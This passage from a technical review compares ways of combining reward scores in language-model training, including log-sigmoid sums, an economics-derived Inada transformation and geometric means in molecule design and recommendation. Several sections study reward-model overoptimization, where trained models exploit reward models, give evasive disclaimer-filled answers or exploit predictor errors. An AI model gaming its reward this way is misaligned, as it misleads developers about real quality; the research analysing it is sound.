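In the two-criterion experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of log-sigmoid rewards with a weighted sum of raw rewards. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the raw sum and reported the best-performing weights. They optimized each combined reward in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-k sampling with k up to 191.

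A response won if its T5-XXL scores were above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. About half of the starting model's responses are above the median on each criterion, so about 25% would be above both if the two scores were independent. The scores were negatively correlated in the starting model, so its actual share was probably lower.

This metric requires both scores to pass a threshold, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. Suppose one response is 3.5 points above the median on helpfulness and 0.5 below it on harmlessness, while another is 1.3 above on both. The equally weighted raw sum favours the first response, by 3.0 to 2.6. With both references at the median, the log-sigmoid sum favours the second, by −0.48 to −1.00. If T5-XXL gives similar scores, only the second response counts as a win.

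The log-sigmoid sum produced more wins than the raw sum under both best-of-k and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, its lead was largest at high KL divergences, where the raw sum's performance declined.

At k = 191, and at a KL divergence of about 14 in reinforcement learning, the log-sigmoid sum often produced responses with two similar scores, while the raw sum more often produced responses with one score much higher than the other. Wang and colleagues take this as direct evidence of logical AND behaviour. It does show that the rule changed the balance of scores as intended, but the share of responses above both medians is a better test of success, because two equally poor scores are also balanced.

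The reported two-criterion win rates come from T5-XXL alone, whereas the single-criterion experiments also used PaLM 2 as an evaluator. The two-criterion metric also closely resembles the objective of the log-sigmoid sum. In best-of-k, both references were the starting model's median, which is also the threshold for a win, so the log-sigmoid sum was a smooth version of the test, computed with a smaller reward model. The metric is a fair test of whether the method achieves its stated goal, but it doesn't show that the responses were acceptable in absolute terms.

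Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset for reinforcement learning because helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension. The combined training therefore left out the conversations Anthropic collected for harmlessness, which makes the result weaker evidence about difficult safety requests. The experiment also combined only two criteria, so it doesn't show whether the method still works with five or ten, where errors from the independence assumption could be much larger.

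Wang and colleagues also set the references only after seeing which weights worked best for the raw sum, so the experiment didn't test a way to choose references without first running the baseline. A developer who had to guess the references might get a smaller improvement. Setting the references afterwards doesn't clearly bias the comparison towards the transform, since the researchers had tuned the raw sum directly on the evaluation metrics.

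### What produced the advantage

Wang and colleagues argue that there is little overoptimization in best-of-k or at low KL divergences, because the model is still close to its starting point, so the two-criterion improvement there must come mainly from the logical AND. At high KL divergences, they say, the transform also helps by reducing overoptimization.

The best-of-k results support this argument well. With one criterion, the log-sigmoid doesn't change the order of responses to a prompt, so best-of-k selects the same response with or without it. Any difference with two criteria must therefore come from how the rule combines the scores. The amount of optimization is also modest. The formula for best-of-k gives a KL divergence of about 4.3 at k = 191, compared with about 14 for the reinforcement learning models in the joint distributions.

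Even so, best-of-k doesn't fully separate the two effects. The response with the highest raw sum often has one extreme score, and an extreme score is more likely to include a large error in the response's favour. In the example above, part of the helpfulness score of 3.5 might be a mistake. Ranking by the log-sigmoid sum favours the response with 1.3 on both criteria, which avoids the weak harmlessness score and also reduces the effect of any error in the high helpfulness score.

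The argument from low KL divergences in reinforcement learning is weaker, because the transform also led there in the single-criterion experiments, where there was nothing to combine. Some of its early lead with two criteria may therefore have the same cause, perhaps that the transform directs more of the training towards prompts with poor responses.

Adding the raw scores first and then applying a single log-sigmoid to the total could separate the effects. This rule would flatten high rewards but still let a high helpfulness score make up for a low harmlessness score. If the sum of separate log-sigmoids did better at the same KL divergence, that would be stronger evidence that the logical AND helps. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

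The two effects may also reinforce each other. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues report that overoptimization was worse with the weighted sum than with a single raw reward. They attribute this to the weighted sum encouraging very high harmlessness scores, which leads the model to exploit the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score up. If they are right, preventing compensation also reduces overoptimization, so it would be misleading to divide the improvement neatly between the two effects.

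### Centring and the log-sigmoid on their own

The transform subtracts a prompt-specific reference (centring) and applies the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on helpfulness.

Centring alone performed the same as the raw reward, as expected, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out under ideal training. Centring can reduce the variance of training updates, but this did not visibly improve performance in this experiment.

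The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference of zero for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward. The flattening of high rewards therefore has to begin at a sensible score for each prompt to be enough by itself. *Reward Model Aggregation*, an earlier workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues on logical operations for combining rewards, also stressed the importance of proper reference values.

*SHIFT* (2026) reports a similar problem in training video generators. Its reward models are classifiers that output an unbounded number, and the paper compares using that number directly with applying a sigmoid first. The sigmoid pushed many rewards close to 0 or 1, so differences between responses in the same group became tiny and training effectively stalled. *SHIFT* therefore uses the raw numbers and limits the size of the resulting advantages. The parallel with the log-sigmoid holds only for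 scores far above the reference, where both functions are flat.

### Later tests

Fu and colleagues independently tested the log-sigmoid transform with a single reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on a general preference dataset using PPO. They set the log-sigmoid's reference at the 85th percentile, as in the original single-criterion helpfulness experiment. They compared the log-sigmoid with several alternatives, including their own bounded utility, the centred sigmoid σ(r − r_ref).

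The table shows results after one pass through the training data, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, and is corrected for response length. MT-Bench scores are for two-turn conversations and range from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average response length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
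| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented most of the collapse seen with the raw score, but it didn't stop overoptimization. During training, the measured reward kept rising while the win rate on test prompts fell. The final model's responses were also much longer than the starting model's. Its win rate was 53.8% without the length correction, but this small lead disappears with the correction.

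One possible reason is that the reference was too high. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted chance of beating a response from the starting model matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to about 80%, then became less reliable. Suppose the 85th-percentile reference is 1.4 points above a typical response. A response with an 80% chance of beating the typical response then has only a 50% chance of beating the reference. The log-sigmoid's slope at that point is still 0.5, so training would keep strongly rewarding higher scores just as they became less reliable. A lower reference might have worked better, but the experiment tested only one reference level for the log-sigmoid.

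Fu and colleagues compared the centred sigmoid with the log-sigmoid at a fixed KL weight of 0.005, not at equal KL divergence. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, while the slope of the log-sigmoid is above 0.5 for every response below its reference. With the same KL weight, the centred sigmoid therefore gives the model less incentive to move away from its starting point. This could account for part of its advantage, since Fu and colleagues also found that increasing the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate under the raw reward.

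Fu and colleagues' experiments on larger models tested only the centred sigmoid against the raw reward. With PPO, the raw reward caused win rates to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while the centred sigmoid kept training stable. Neither reward caused a collapse on Qwen3-4B-Base. With GRPO, which has no critic, the differences were smaller, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the raw reward finished with a slightly higher win rate, about 84% to 81%. They say that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. If the log-sigmoid behaves similarly, its advantage over a raw reward would be smaller for developers who monitor quality closely and stop early.

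Three of the researchers behind the original log-sigmoid experiments also worked on *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which takes a related approach. It replaces each score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. This "calibrated" reward uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point or the spread of its scores for a given prompt.

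A response's calibrated reward, C, is the share of responses it beats. Ideal training with log C as the utility multiplies the response's starting probability by C^(1/λ). If there are no ties, best-of-k sampling multiplies it by a factor proportional to C^(k−1), because the other k − 1 samples must all score lower. Ideal training on log C therefore reproduces best-of-k sampling when 1/λ = k − 1.

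Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration reduces overoptimization and improves win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. This supports measuring a score against the starting model's responses to the same prompt. But they optimize the two criteria separately, and Fu and colleagues use a single reward, so neither group tests whether the log-sigmoid sum acts as a logical AND. Maura-Rivero and colleagues combine the two criteria, but with a different concave function.

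## A concave utility function borrowed from economics

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to scores before adding them, but they take its shape from economics, whereas the log-sigmoid transform follows from a yes-or-no goal. Their Inada Reward Transformation gives more weight to very low scores and less to further gains on satisfactory scores. They released it as a preprint in January 2025, and a May 2026 workshop version has the same results.

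### The Inada conditions

In economics, a utility function u(x) gives the satisfaction a person gets from x units of a good. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use bread to explain the four conditions they want it to meet:

1. More bread always gives more utility, so the slope u′(x) is positive.
2. Each extra piece adds less than the one before, so the slope falls as x grows.
3. With unlimited bread, another piece adds nothing, so the slope approaches zero as x goes to infinity.
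4. For someone with no bread, the first piece is hugely valuable, so the slope goes to infinity as x approaches zero.

The conditions are best known from economic growth theory, where they apply to output as a function of capital. *The Uzawa Two-Sector*, a page on growth models, credits them to Ken-Ichi Inada (1963).

A standard function that meets all four is the constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility. For a positive amount C and a parameter γ > 0,

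> U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) if γ ≠ 1, and U(C) = log C if γ = 1.

The utility function's slope is C^(−γ), so γ sets how fast extra units lose value. Doubling C halves the value of the next unit at γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at γ = 2. At γ = 0, which the formula also allows, the function is a straight line and the second, third and fourth conditions fail.

The name comes from choices between gambles. A person with γ = 1 is indifferent between 2 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4, and between 20 units and an even chance of 10 or 40. In language model training, the gamble is which response the model produces. If two models have the same average score, a concave utility favours the one whose scores vary less. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different way to add risk aversion, which leaves the scores unchanged and maximizes their average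 over the worst fraction of responses.

Adding the CRRA utilities of several positive scores ranks responses in the same order as the power mean of those scores with exponent p = 1 − γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the ranking of the geometric mean, and as γ becomes very large, the ranking approaches that of the minimum.

### The piecewise rule

Reward scores can be negative, where CRRA utility generally has no value. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the CRRA curve only above a threshold τ and a straight line below it:

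> IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and IRT(r) = β · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ.

Adding 1 makes the two pieces meet at the threshold, because U(1) = 0 for every γ. The slope just above the threshold is always 1, and the slope below it is β. At β = 1 and γ = 0, the rule returns the raw score minus τ. The table shows the setting from Maura-Rivero and colleagues' main experiment, β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0.

| Raw score | Transformed score | Slope |
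|---|---|---|
| −4 | −8.00 | 2 |
| −1 | −2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2 below, 1 above |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Despite its name, the rule doesn't meet the Inada conditions. It uses only the part of the CRRA curve where C is above 1 and replaces the steep part between 0 and 1 with a straight line. The slope never exceeds 2, so the fourth condition fails. The slope is also constant below the threshold, so the second condition fails there. A drop from −1 to −2 therefore reduces utility exactly as much as a drop from −9 to −10. The rule gives more weight to changes in bad scores than to changes in good ones, but it gives no extra weight when the scores are very bad.

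The logarithm's slope approaches zero at high scores, but the logarithm has no upper limit, while the log-sigmoid levels off at zero. This difference matters because Fu and colleagues found that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced overoptimization in PPO. The logarithm still grows so slowly that offsetting a very low score on one criterion takes an extremely high score on another. If the rule applies to both criteria, a response that scores −1 on harmlessness needs a helpfulness score of about 6.4 to bring its total back to zero, and a response that scores −5 needs about 22,000.

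The threshold is also the same for every prompt, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues contrast with the prompt-dependent references of the log-sigmoid transform. A fixed threshold makes the strength of training depend on each prompt's arbitrary zero point, just as a constant reference does for the log-sigmoid. If two responses to a prompt score −1 and 1, their transformed scores differ by 2.69 at the chosen setting. The difference would be 0.51 if the reward model scored both responses 3 points higher, and 4 if it scored both 3 points lower.

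### Transforming only one score

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a "full" version of their method, which transforms every score, and a "partial" one, which transforms only some. In their main experiment, they used a partial version that added the transformed harmlessness score to the raw helpfulness score. They wanted to strongly discourage harmful responses while keeping the original helpfulness signal. They report no results for the full version.

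This choice weakens the logical AND. With raw helpfulness scores, extra helpfulness can still offset harm at a constant rate, now two units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness below the threshold. The logarithm flattens only the harmlessness score, so it mainly stops extra harmlessness from offsetting poor helpfulness.

The effect shows in Wang and colleagues' balanced response (90% on both criteria) and lopsided response (99% on helpfulness, 45% on harmlessness). The table uses the log-odds as raw scores and sets the threshold at the reference's score.

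| Rule | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Harmlessness transformed (β = 2, γ = 1) | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Harmlessness transformed (β = 2, γ = 0) | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Both transformed (β = 2, γ = 1) | 2.32 | 1.32 |

The rule in the second row, which the experiment used, breaks the tie in favour of the lopsided response. The logarithm lowers the balanced response's score by about one point because that response is comfortably harmless, while the doubled penalty lowers the lopsided response's score by only 0.2. Removing the curvature, or transforming both scores, reverses the result.

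The rule does better against more serious harm. If a response has only a 10% chance on harmlessness, its helpfulness score must reach about 7.8 to match the balanced response, compared with 6.6 under the raw sum. But the protection comes entirely from the steeper line, and a helpful enough response can still overcome it.

### The Gemma experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and built both reward models from the same model. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons but, like Wang and colleagues, took the reinforcement learning prompts only from the helpfulness data.

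The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes a sampled response more probable if its reward is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. A value network, like the critic in PPO, predicted the expected reward. Each run lasted 20,000 steps with λ = 0.2. The comparison baseline was the unweighted sum of the two raw scores.

Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from the same family, compared responses from the transformed-reward model and the baseline. It judged helpfulness on about 2,000 prompts from the helpfulness data and harmlessness on about 2,000 from the harmlessness data. The win rate is the share of wins among untied comparisons, while the average preference counts a tie as half a win.

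The transformed model had a win rate of 0.75 and an average preference of 0.61 on harmlessness. Both figures were 0.52 on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that the judge preferred their model's harmlessness 75% of the time, but 55% of the comparisons were ties. The transformed model won about 34% of all comparisons and lost about 11%. The prompt for the harmlessness judge ended with a sample verdict that declared a tie, which may have made ties more common.

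The two measures also come from different prompts, so they don't show how often a single response was both helpful and harmless. A model could improve on both averages by being harmless on some prompts and helpful on others. Wang and colleagues' two-criterion metric tests a logical AND more directly because it requires one response to pass both thresholds.

The sample responses suggest that the baseline was badly overoptimized. Its answer to a question about how to check a surge protector was a request for clarification, followed by "I hope this helps!", a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor. Its answers about hot dog toppings and food culture included similar medical disclaimers. The transformed model's answers to these prompts stayed on topic. This is an improvement, but almost any change that made the model exploit the reward models more slowly might have helped, including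 a larger KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used the same λ for both models and don't report how far each moved from its starting point.

### Removing each part of the rule

To see which part of the rule mattered, Maura-Rivero and colleagues set β = 1 to remove the extra penalty below the threshold and, separately, set γ = 0 to remove the curvature above it. Every row compares a model against the same linear baseline.

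| Setting (τ = 0) | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Harmlessness preference | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule (β = 2, γ = 1) | 0.75 | 55% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 19% | 0.52 |
| No extra penalty (β = 1, γ = 1) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.57 | 0.07 | 45% | 0.27 |
| No curvature (β = 2, γ = 0) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 16% | 0.59 |

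Without the extra penalty, the model became evasive and lost nearly all the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. Without the curvature, it was slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful, and its preference score averaged 0.58 over the two criteria, compared with 0.565 for the full rule.

If these results are taken at face value, the benefit comes mainly from the straight line below the threshold, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues added themselves, and little comes from the curve they took from economics. They find this unsurprising, because β is the parameter that heavily penalizes harmful responses.

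However, the result for β = 1 is hard to reconcile with that explanation. This setting differs from the baseline only in that harmlessness above zero earns less reward. That should weaken the incentive to give safe but empty answers, yet the model gave far more of them. The collapse in helpfulness also depended on the threshold. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the helpfulness win rate was 0.07 at τ = 0, but 0.34 at τ = −10, 0.52 at τ = −1 and 0.59 at τ = 5. If the missing penalty were the cause, helpfulness should also have collapsed at the nearby threshold of −1.

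Increasing the penalty further didn't have the intended effect either. With γ = 1 and τ = 0, raising β from 1 to 2 and then 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.88 to 0.75 and then 0.59, while helpfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.52 and then 0.63. With γ = 0, tripling the penalty on harmful responses lowered the harmlessness win rate to 0.25.

### Runs that should have matched the baseline

The appendix reveals a more serious problem for the main result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained five models with β = 1, γ = 0 and a non-zero threshold τ, transforming either the helpfulness or the harmlessness score. With these settings, the rule only subtracts τ from the score. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the ideal trained model, so these five models should perform like the baseline.

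| Score transformed | Constant added | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +5 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Helpfulness | +3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness | +10 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Harmlessness | +1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Harmlessness | −5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Adding 3 to every helpfulness score gave win rates of 0.75 and 0.52, matching the headline result without a concave curve or extra penalty. The five models' win rates against the baseline averaged 0.60 on harmlessness and 0.56 on helpfulness. This suggests that the baseline run was a poor example of what a linear reward can do.

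One explanation is chance variation between training runs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that REINFORCE runs with identical settings converged at significantly different rates when the reward combined accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Another is that the constant affects training before the value network has learned to include it in its predictions. The extra 3 points put the reward for nearly every early response above the network's prediction, so training reinforces responses it would otherwise have discouraged. Neither explanation involves how the rule combines helpfulness and harmlessness.

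The standard errors of about 0.01 on the average preferences measure uncertainty from the sample of test comparisons for a given pair of models, not how much the result would change if the models were trained again. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The search for the best setting adds to the problem. It covered 24 combinations of β, γ and τ for harmlessness and selected the one with the highest average win rate on validation prompts. Choosing the best of many runs favours one that did well by chance, and fresh test prompts don't correct for this because they are run on the same trained model. The linear baseline had no comparable search over weights, unlike the raw sum in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

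### The missing reweighted baseline

Doubling the slope for harmful responses is close to doubling the weight on harmlessness, so a weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness is the obvious alternative to rule out. Maura-Rivero and colleagues didn't train a model on one. Their closest runs used τ = 5. If nearly all harmlessness scores were below 5, the rule would reduce to a weighted sum with weight β on harmlessness, plus a constant, but they don't say whether the scores were that low.

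With β = 2, the win rates for the two values of γ were 0.54 and 0.60 on harmlessness, and 0.21 and 0.09 on helpfulness. On those figures, doubling the weight was much worse than the chosen rule. But with β = 3, helpfulness recovered to 0.57 in both runs while harmlessness fell to 0.40 and 0.28. A larger weight on harmlessness should not make a model less harmless and more helpful, so we can't tell from these runs whether a well-chosen weight would match the transformation. A fair test would give the weighted sum the same number of tuning runs, train each chosen rule several times and compare the models at similar KL divergences.

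## Geometric means of bounded scores in molecule design and ranking

Unlike the Inada transformation, a geometric mean can't take negative reward scores, so developers usually convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1 first. This conversion affects training as much as the mean itself does. Two systems from 2026 that use this much older method show the effect. C-MORAL trains language models to improve molecules, and OneTrans-GSR chooses and orders the items that an online shop shows to a customer.

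### Desirability functions and drug-likeness

Process engineers have to choose settings that give a product several good qualities at once. Harrington introduced "desirability" for this purpose in 1965, and Derringer and Suich refined it in 1980. According to *Multiple responses*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the method starts from the idea that a product is completely unacceptable if any one of its qualities is outside the desired limits. Each quality gets a desirability between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (ideal), and the overall score is the geometric mean of these values.

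The guide works through Derringer and Suich's example of a rubber compound for tyre treads. The rubber's hardness should be between 60 and 75, and ideally 67.5, so desirability rises in a straight line from 0 at 60 to 1 at 67.5 and falls back to 0 at 75. The best recipe has a predicted hardness of 69.26, which gives a desirability of 0.76. The other three qualities have desirabilities of 0.34, 1.0 and 0.49, and the geometric mean of all four is 0.596. The predictions come from equations fitted to 20 experiments, and the equation for the quality with a desirability of 1.0 fits its data poorly. NIST therefore stresses testing the chosen recipe.

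Chemists use the same method to judge whether a molecule resembles a drug. In *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012) proposed the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED), a geometric mean of eight desirability scores for properties such as molecular mass. They fitted the desirability functions to 771 approved oral drugs instead of choosing them by hand, so a molecule scores well on a property if its value is common among those drugs. They compared QED with the opinions of 79 chemists at AstraZeneca. Compounds that the chemists would want to work on had an average QED of 0.67, and the others averaged 0.49.

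With eight properties, one bad value has a limited effect. If one desirability is 0.1 and the other seven are 1, the geometric mean is 0.75. *Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods* presents this tolerance as a strength of QED, because an unfavourable property may be acceptable when the others are close to ideal. For a developer who wants a logical AND, the tolerance is a weakness that grows with the number of criteria. The product without the eighth root would be 0.1, so taking the root makes the penalty for a single failure much smaller, although it doesn't change how the rule ranks molecules.

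### How the rule treats a weak score

Suppose one response scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three criteria, and another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has a higher arithmetic mean (0.63 vs. 0.50) but a lower geometric mean (0.43 vs. 0.50).

The reason is that the geometric mean is most sensitive to its lowest score. Write GM for the geometric mean of r₁, …, rₙ. Its logarithm is

> log GM = (log r₁ + … + log rₙ)/n.

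Differentiating both sides with respect to one score gives (1/GM) · ∂GM/∂rᵢ = 1/(n · rᵢ), so

> ∂GM/∂rᵢ = GM/(n · rᵢ).

For the first response, this slope is 1.44 for the weak score, nine times the 0.16 for each strong one. Under the arithmetic mean, all three slopes are 0.33. The steep slope also means that a small improvement in the weak score, to a still poor 0.154, is enough for the first response to tie with the second.

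Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of sampled responses rather than following these slopes directly, so a steep slope helps only if some of the samples differ on the weak criterion. If every sampled response scores 0.1 on it, that criterion multiplies every reward by the same factor, and the comparison gives no information about how to improve it.

A score of exactly zero causes a different problem. Responses with scores of (0, 0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0.2, 0.2) both have a geometric mean of 0, so they get the same reward even though the first is better on two criteria. A common remedy is a floor, a small positive number that replaces any lower score. With a floor of 0.0001, the two responses get different rewards, 0.043 and 0.016.

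The floor also determines how much a failure lowers the reward. With a floor of 0.01, the first response gets 0.20, the same as a response that scores 0.20 on every criterion. With the lower floor, it gets only 0.043. Whatever the floor, improvements that stay below it don't raise the reward.

### C-MORAL: improving molecules without spoiling them

In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train language models that read and write molecules as text. Each prompt gives a molecule and lists which of its properties to improve and which to preserve. These properties include QED, predicted toxicity and the ability to enter the brain.

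The properties have very different scales, so the researchers pass each one through a sigmoid. For a property v that should rise, the score is

> s = σ(α · (v − T)),

where the target T is the starting value plus a required margin Δ. The steepness α is proportional to 5/Δ, so that reaching the target means the same on every property. If α is exactly 5/Δ, a molecule scores 0.007 at its starting value, 0.5 at the target and 0.993 at twice the required improvement.

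For a property that should stay the same, the score multiplies two sigmoids, one for each end of the allowed range:

> s = σ(α · (U − v)) · σ(α · (v − L)),

where L and U are the starting value minus and plus Δ. An unchanged property scores 0.987, and a property at the edge of the range scores about 0.5. The reward is the geometric mean of all these scores. A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so the formula doesn't need a floor.

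In this task, an arithmetic mean lets high scores on some properties compensate for failure on another. Suppose a prompt asks the model to improve one property and preserve two others. If the model returns the molecule unchanged, the scores are 0.007, 0.987 and 0.987. If it returns a molecule that only just meets all three requirements, each score is 0.5. The arithmetic mean is higher for the unchanged molecule (0.66 against 0.50), while the geometric mean is higher for the molecule that meets the requirements (0.50 against 0.19).

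The logarithm of C-MORAL's reward is a sum of log-sigmoids divided by the number of properties, with the targets and range limits acting as the reference rewards in the log-sigmoid transform. C-MORAL's reward and the log-sigmoid transform therefore rank molecules for a given prompt identically, but they reward improvements differently. Raising the geometric mean from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to C-MORAL's reward, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4. Both changes increase the logarithm by the same amount.

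#### Results

The researchers used GRPO to train existing chemistry models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four sampled molecules per prompt and a KL penalty. They also tried GDPO, a variant that standardizes each property's scores within the group before combining them. Standardized scores can be negative, so this version replaces the geometric mean with a smooth minimum, −log(exp(−A₁) + … + exp(−Aₙ)), where Aᵢ is the standardized score on property i.

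The table shows results for the Mistral model on five tasks. A molecule succeeds if every property to be improved improves by at least its margin and every other property stays within its range. Strict success requires every property to reach a fixed, near-optimal threshold. Similarity measures how much of the original structure remains.

| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
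| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean with sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum with sigmoid scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than its starting point. Gao, Jeon and colleagues say this happened because training improved the easy properties and sacrificed the rest.

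The GRPO rows don't establish this explanation, because none of them uses an arithmetic mean of sigmoid scores. Without the sigmoid, a property with a wide numerical range can dominate a sum. For example, the required margin for one measure of fat solubility is 1.0, while the margins for the other properties are 0.1 or 0.2. A geometric mean avoids this problem, because multiplying one property's scores by ten multiplies every molecule's geometric mean by the same factor, which GRPO then cancels. The increase from 24.2% to 39.7% could therefore come partly from removing the effect of scale, and applying the sigmoid before summing would also remove it.

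The GDPO rows are better evidence for the aggregation rule. GDPO already puts the properties on a common scale, yet the arithmetic mean did even worse there. The smooth minimum raised success from 9.5% to 37.3%, which suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. The paper gives only one figure for each setting and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Its implementation appendix also conflicts with the main text by describing both algorithms as adding the rewards linearly, though it may just be restating the standard algorithms.

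On five further tasks that the paper calls out-of-domain, GRPO with the full rule raised the Mistral model's success rate from 24.4% to 39.5%. The gains were uneven, with success rising from 45.4% to 71.8% on one task but only from 1.4% to 3.4% on another. The reinforcement learning data contained 10,000 molecules for each of the ten tasks, so "out-of-domain" seems to mean that the five tasks were new to the starting model, even though C-MORAL then trained on them.

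The same property predictors supplied the training rewards and determined all these success rates, so a molecule that exploited a predictor's error would count as a success. The test also generated 20 candidates per molecule and kept a successful one if there was any. The results therefore show that the rule makes predicted joint success more common, but not that the molecules would have these properties in a laboratory.

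### Do weighted sums lead to extremes?

Gao, Jeon and colleagues also give a geometric argument against sums. On a plot of every possible molecule's scores on two properties, the Pareto front consists of the molecules that can't be beaten on one property without a loss on the other. The researchers write that this front is typically "strictly concave" and that maximizing a sum over it inevitably leads to an extreme, a molecule that does very well on one property and poorly on the other.

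Whether a sum leads to an extreme depends on which way the front bends:

| Front | Scores in the middle | Sum in the middle | Sum at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulges outwards: x² + y² = 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Bends inwards: √x + √y = 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

An equally weighted sum selects the middle of the first front but an end of the second, where no other weights would select the middle either. The geometric mean selects the middle of both. The argument therefore depends on the front bending inwards, although in the usual mathematical sense "concave" describes a curve that bulges outwards. The paper illustrates its claim with a diagram and doesn't report the shape of any measured front.

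The shape of the front also depends on how the developer scales the scores. Raising both scores to the fourth power turns the first front exactly into the second. The molecules and their order on each property stay the same, but a sum now selects a molecule at one extreme. A normalization step can therefore create the problem that the geometric mean is supposed to solve.

For single outputs, a weighted sum can select only options on the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the plotted points (*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2021). Suppose three molecules score (0.95, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95) and (0.4, 0.4). The balanced molecule is below the line between the other two, so it loses for every choice of weights. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would be above the line and would win with equal weights.

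A language model, however, can randomize between outputs. If it produced each lopsided molecule half the time, it would average 0.5 on both properties, which beats the balanced molecule's 0.4. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when a policy can randomize, the set of achievable averages is convex, so the front for averages can't bend inwards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that mixing policies found with weighted sums can reach every point on that front.

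*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for its class of decision problems, that even when the goal is nonlinear, if it depends only on averages, the best policy is a mixture of non-random Pareto-optimal policies, with at most as many policies as objectives. So if the aim is good averages, an inward-bending front of single outputs is no reason to give up weighted sums. The developer would still have to choose the mixture, because the weights that make both extremes optimal make every mixture of them equally good.

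In drug design, good averages across molecules are the wrong aim because each molecule has to meet all the requirements. Every molecule from the mixture fails on one property, and a chemist can't combine the good half of one with the good half of another. C-MORAL takes the geometric mean of each molecule's scores before averaging across molecules, which gives the lopsided molecules 0.22 each and the balanced one 0.40. The best argument for this rule is that it fits the need for every molecule to meet all the requirements. The shape of the Pareto front only determines whether a sum of scores would fail to produce such molecules.

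The KL penalty further weakens the claim that sums "inevitably" produce extremes, because a sum approaches them only as the penalty becomes weak. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the exponential solution to a weighted sum, and under that solution the trained policy keeps a spread of outputs. In the example, the unweighted sums are 1.0 for each lopsided molecule and 0.8 for the balanced one. Ideal training at λ = 1 would raise the probability of each lopsided molecule relative to the balanced one by a factor of only 1.2. At λ = 0.05 the factor would be about 55.

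### OneTrans-GSR: scores relative to the group

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, applies a geometric mean to slates, which are ordered lists of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements. Its model generates a slate one item at a time, much as a language model chooses words. Reward models score the whole slate on expected clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases within 14 days.

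For each request, training samples 32 slates and rescales their scores on each objective:

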